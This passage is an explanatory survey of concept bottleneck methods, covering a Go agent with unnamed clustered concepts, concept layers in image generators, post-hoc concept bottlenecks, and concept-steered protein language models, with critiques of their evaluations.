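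Raman and colleagues also tried the method on the CUB bird dataset, starting from all 312 attributes. It selected the same 112 that researchers normally use. A simple rule that favors concepts present in about half of the examples also selected those 112, which suggests that the standard list for CUB is easy to find by other means.

### Concepts that nobody named

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) uses no human concepts. It trains an ordinary agent to play Go on a small 7 × 7 board. The agent's network turns each position into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the positions into 64 groups. A new policy then chooses its move from the group number alone. This policy won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted agent.

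To find out which groups matter, Pravetz replaced the policy's moves in one group at a time with random legal moves. The unmodified policy won every game in this test. Randomising group 47, which covered a third of all positions, lowered the win rate only to 90.6%, while randomising group 16, which covered 15.4%, lowered it to 51.8%. A concept's frequency is evidently a poor guide to its importance, which is also the reason to select concepts by their effect on decisions.

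However, nobody knows what group 16 stands for. Repeating the clustering from another random start also gives considerably different groups, so group 16 in one run need not match group 16 in another. Pravetz shows that changing the group number changes the chosen move 69.4% of the time, and concludes that the groups cause the decisions. That is true, but it follows from the design, because the group number is the policy's only input.

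The opponent was also weak on such a small board. In one of Pravetz's tests, a policy with a single fixed response to every position won 97.2% of its games. On Breakout, where the player has to track a moving ball, the same method scored 0.3 points per life, no better than random play, while the unrestricted agent scored 15.1. Pravetz attributes this to the groups not recording which way the ball is moving. Frames that look alike can call for opposite actions, but the policy can't respond differently to them because they are in the same group.

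### Turning the bottleneck around

A generator with a concept bottleneck uses concepts to produce an image, whereas a classifier predicts them from one. Changing "smiling" from 0 to 1 should add a smile and leave the rest of the face unchanged.

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) puts a concept layer inside three kinds of image generator: variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild images; generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to spot its fakes; and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. The layer has the same form in all three. It follows the concept embedding model, which has two vectors per concept and mixes them using a probability. A user steers the output by replacing that probability.

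No list of concepts can describe everything in a picture. Hair colour and a smile leave out the pose, the lighting and the background, so a generator with only named concepts could not draw a complete face. Ismail and colleagues therefore add a side channel, a vector with no concept label, which this model needs to supply the rest.

Like any side channel, the unnamed vector could also store the smile and counteract a change to the named concept. The training loss tries to prevent this:

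L = L_task + α L_con + β L_orth

L_task is the generator's usual loss and L_con is the concept loss. L_orth is the average absolute cosine between the unnamed vector and each concept's vector, so it is 0 when the unnamed vector is perpendicular to all the concept vectors.

The named and unnamed vectors can be perpendicular and still carry the same information. If s is the strength of the smile, the named vector could be (s, 0) and the unnamed one (0, s). Their cosine is 0, but s can be read exactly from either. Penalising the covariance between the two parts can also miss shared information. Suppose an unnamed value is always 0 when a concept is absent, and 1 or −1 equally often when it is present. The covariance is 0, yet the value always shows whether the concept is present. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this in a model of single cells, where the named concepts are known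 facts about a cell and the unnamed part has to absorb differences such as the identity of the donor. It keeps the design of an earlier concept bottleneck generator but replaces the covariance penalty with a kernel-based one, which can also detect nonlinear relationships.

### Does the requested concept appear?

To measure control, Ismail and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept on real images, with an accuracy of at least 98%. They generated images until they had 1,000 that the classifier judged to lack the concept. Then they switched the concept on, generated those images again, and counted how many the classifier now judged to have it. The table compares the concept layer with the best result from the standard ways of steering each kind of generator, which feed in the desired concepts as an extra input or use them to guide the generation.

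| Generator | Method | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Best standard method | 18.5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| GAN | Concept layer | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion | Best standard method | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion | Concept layer | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Autoencoder | Best standard method | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Autoencoder | Concept layer | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

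The concept layer did best in every comparison, but even its best result was only about one success in four. Going from 8 to 40 face concepts hardly affected it, while the standard GANs nearly stopped responding. The standard methods' scores are surprisingly low for methods so widely used to steer image generators, so the versions tested may have been weak.

The measure also doesn't detect unintended changes. If switching on "smiling" produced a smiling picture of someone else, the result would count as a success. Running the classifiers for the other concepts before and after the switch would show how much else had changed.

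Image quality needs a separate measure. The usual one is the Fréchet inception distance, which runs real and generated images through a standard network and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

where r stands for real, g for generated, and tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. Lower is better. This describes a whole collection of images, so it can't show whether one particular face stayed the same after a correction. Ismail and colleagues found that a concept layer did not reduce the quality of StyleGAN2, a GAN that they trained on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They also trained a diffusion model with 155 concepts, including artistic styles, but illustrated its control with sample pictures.

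### Adding concepts to a finished generator

All these generators had to be trained from the start on images with concept labels, which takes a lot of computation and labeling. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead adds concepts to an existing generator. One version inserts a small autoencoder between two layers of the frozen generator. Its encoder turns the activations into concept scores and a remainder that the named concepts don't cover, and its decoder turns both back into activations for the rest of the generator. A lighter version trains only a concept predictor. To change a concept, it searches for an adjustment to the activations that moves the predictor's score.

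Neither version needs real photographs, because the generator produces its own training images and an existing model can label them. On faces and birds, the reported improvement in control averaged about 25% over earlier work, and training was reportedly 4 to 15 times faster. However, the labels' accuracy depends on the model that supplies them, and machine labels for bird and face concepts have often been poor. The search in the lighter version also resembles an adversarial attack, so it could raise the predictor's score without visibly adding the feature. It is therefore especially important that people or a separately trained classifier check the images.

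### Concepts for proteins

Proteins suit this approach because biologists already describe them by measurable properties, such as electric charge. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), also from Ismail's group, builds a concept layer into a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Training adds the same two losses used for the image generators.

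Many concept labels are missing because nobody has measured most properties of most proteins. The method scales each numerical concept to between 0 and 1, replaces missing values with a default, and excludes them from the concept loss. A protein with three known properties out of several hundred therefore contributes to the concept loss only through those three.

A biologist can then raise or lower a concept and have the model rewrite part of the sequence. The researchers report that this changed the intended properties three times as much as other methods did. The layer that turns concepts into amino acids is linear, so a user can see which amino acids each concept makes more likely. The models have between 24 million and 3 billion parameters and predict hidden amino acids about as well as ordinary protein models, so the concept layer seems to reduce accuracy very little here.

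A protein property such as charge can be calculated from the sequence, so control over it is easier to check than control over a smile in a generated photograph. But finding out whether the altered protein still folds and does its job takes a laboratory experiment.
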